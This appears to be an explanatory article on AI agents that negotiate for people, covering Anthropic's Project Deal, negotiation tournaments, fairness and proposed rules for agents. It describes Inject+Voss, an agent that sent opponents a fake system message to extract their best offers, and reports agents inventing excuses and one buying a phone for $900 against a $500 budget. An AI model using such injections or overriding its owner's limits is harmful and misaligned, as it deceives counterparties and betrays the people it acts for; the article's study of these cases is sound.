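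It is not clear that the owners noticed a difference between the models. In the survey, they saw and ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

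With only 28 people, though, the ranking could easily miss a real preference. If 61% of owners preferred Opus, as in this sample, detecting that preference reliably would take well over a hundred people. The runs also differed in which items each person sold and bought, which may matter more to an owner than a few dollars in price.

### What a ten-minute interview leaves out

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had matched his taste so well. But the agent evidently had no information about the snowboard he owned, and a second one is worth much less to him. These agents had to work with whatever came up in the interview. Some negotiation researchers propose agents that can go back to their owners with questions, which could avoid this kind of mistake.

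The agents sometimes made up details they didn't have. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. This was harmless, and the outing went ahead, but an agent that models its opponent could mistake such a remark for information about the person the other agent represents.

Employees also told their agents how to bargain. Mark said it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Anthropic did not assign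 these styles at random, and it relied on Claude to judge from the interviews who had asked for aggression, so the analysis may have missed an effect.

Instructions mattered much more in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, which separated how much a delay really costs the owner from how patient the agent is told to be. The patience in the instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the profit. An owner can therefore do better by misdescribing her preferences to her own agent, though the best level of patience to specify depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Perhaps these instructions had more effect because a number for patience changes when an agent concedes, whereas "negotiate hard" mostly changes how it talks.

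An agent can also know what its owner wants and disregard it. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, but the agent bought it for $900.

### A book for everyone

Anthropic published the results of another experiment in September 2026, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. Employees had their agents swap the employees' books for ones they would find more interesting. The agents advertised the books, discussed swaps and made the deals themselves. Agents told to be as tough as possible did slightly better. More cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everybody would get a book.

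Suppose four employees each bring a book they have already read. With invented utilities, their agents might have two options:

| Swaps | Maya | Nils | Omar | Pia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya with Nils; Omar and Pia don't want each other's books | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Maya with Pia, and Nils with Omar | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 26 |

Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because moving to the second makes Maya worse off. If her agent chooses the second, it gives up 3 units of her utility so that Omar and Pia can have 7 each. In effect, the agent has applied to the group a welfare function that Maya may not have chosen.

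Whether the agent served her depends on what she wanted. Somebody like Mark, who said in Project Deal that he wanted to help other people explore their hobbies, might be delighted. Somebody who only asked for the most interesting book would have ended up with a worse one than she could have had. An instruction to be cooperative is ambiguous, because it could mean being pleasant to deal with or giving up the better book. The agent could ask her which she meant, if the rules allowed it. Otherwise, pursuing her own interests seems the safer default, since she can still be generous with the book once she has it.

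The argument for cooperative agents is stronger if the owners choose their agents before they know who will be in Maya's position. An owner equally likely to be any of the four expects 6.5 from the second option and 3.75 from the first, so all four could agree to use agents that look after everyone. But each would still gain by secretly sending a tough agent. The cooperative agents also have to rely on what the other agents report about their owners' tastes, and a tough agent could exaggerate how disappointed its owner would be.

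### Warm words and hard offers

A much larger contest shows more clearly what a tough or friendly style achieves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three settings: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so the agents could increase their combined gain by trading concessions.

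The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. An agent could have both warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pursuing its own).

| | All negotiations | Only negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | more points for themselves, more value claimed and more value created | fewer points for themselves, no clear effect on value created |
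| More dominant agents | more value claimed on price | more points for themselves and more value claimed on price |

Warm agents did well because they closed more deals, even though they got less from each one. As a hypothetical example, an agent that closes 90% of its negotiations for 50 points each averages 45 points per negotiation, while one that closes 70% for 60 points each averages 42. The warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and both habits were associated with higher rates of agreement.

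MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents at opposite extremes. One, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. The other, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It closed deals, claimed value and left the other side satisfied.

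In the price tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 asked for the most as a seller and did best. Buyers that conceded quickly got a smaller share of the gain and closed fewer deals. This doesn't necessarily favour a ruthless style, because o3 came down from its high opening price, while the ruthless agents in the other contest drove their opponents away. Therapist 2.0's example also suggests that an agent can combine friendly language with hard offers.

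Bergemann and colleagues describe the successful approach as price discrimination, in which the seller charges each buyer according to what that buyer will pay. The seller starts high and learns about the buyer's limit from each refusal. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the buyer's and seller's limits were far enough apart to leave room for mistakes. Every agent in this tournament had its exact price limit and detailed bargaining advice in its instructions, so it faced none of the uncertainty about its owner that led to the second snowboard.

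Neither contest proves that a particular style causes better results. People chose how to write their instructions for Vaccaro's contest, and those who emphasised warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. AI agents supplied the satisfaction ratings, which correlated at 0.58 with human ratings in a separate check. All the negotiations were single encounters, so bad treatment in one could not affect a later one.

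Some agents found a more direct way to learn the other side's limit. Inject+Voss sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from the opening one to the "best and final", and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This is a prompt injection, text that tricks a model into following an outsider's commands. The agent then questioned any offer worse than those its opponent had revealed. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, which counted towards the overall result.

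In a real sale, an owner might not care whether the other agent was satisfied. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that traders reveal their values only when it suits them, but an agent tricked by such a message loses that choice. The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation instead. MIT Sloan reports that before each of nearly 400 negotiations, NegoMate analysed its role, the importance of each issue and the point at which to walk away.

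### Who gets the better negotiator?

Most people cannot afford a professional to negotiate their lease or salary. According to The Insider, Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, suggests that capable agents could make negotiating skills available to them. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that includes 167 human negotiations from a leading business school, claims that the best language agents now perform at the level of MBA students. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

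Vaccaro also sees the opposite risk, that mainly people with money will have access to the strongest models. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated shopping, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, and a small supplier may have no comparable agent.

The cost of running a better model may not be the main obstacle. At the prices that Bergemann and colleagues list, a negotiation with 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) read and 10,000 written would cost about 23 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a buyer, Pro got nearly twice Flash's share of the gain, so the extra 17 cents would pay for itself on almost any purchase. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better agent, though, since DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4.1 as a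 buyer and cost about a seventh as much. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a better predictor of who gained at whose expense than the model's capability rank.

Individuals have a harder time than large companies knowing which agent is good. A company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers can test several models and keep the best. Celine sells one bike, and if her agent gets $38, she can't tell from the sale that another would have got $65. Inequality could therefore persist even if everyone could afford the same models.

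If everyone had a better agent, people would gain less of a price advantage than the comparison with Haiku suggests. In Project Deal, Opus raised the price by $2.68 as a seller and lowered it by $2.45 as a buyer, so the two effects nearly cancel when both sides use Opus. The lasting benefit would have to come from more deals or better terms. Some of the extra deals that Opus made in the mixed runs may have been ones that Haiku agents missed.

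Developers have begun to consider rules for such agents. Anthropic is consulting law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while remaining fair, according to The Insider's account of a Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the plans. The company wants its agents to be able to haggle, obtain refunds and discuss employment contracts. It is studying how insistent the agents should be, when they should ask the owner for confirmation and how far they should trust other agents. One option is a document, signed by the owner, that sets out what the agent may and may not do. Anthropic declined to comment.

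A signed document could show that an agent with a limit of $500 had no authority to spend $900 on a phone. The other side would need to see enough of the document to know that the agent can bind its owner, but not the price limit. The document would not help with wishes the owner never mentioned, so the agent would still need to know when to ask her a question, such as whether she already has a snowboard. Anthropic writes that the legal and policy frameworks for agents that make deals on people's behalf do not yet exist.
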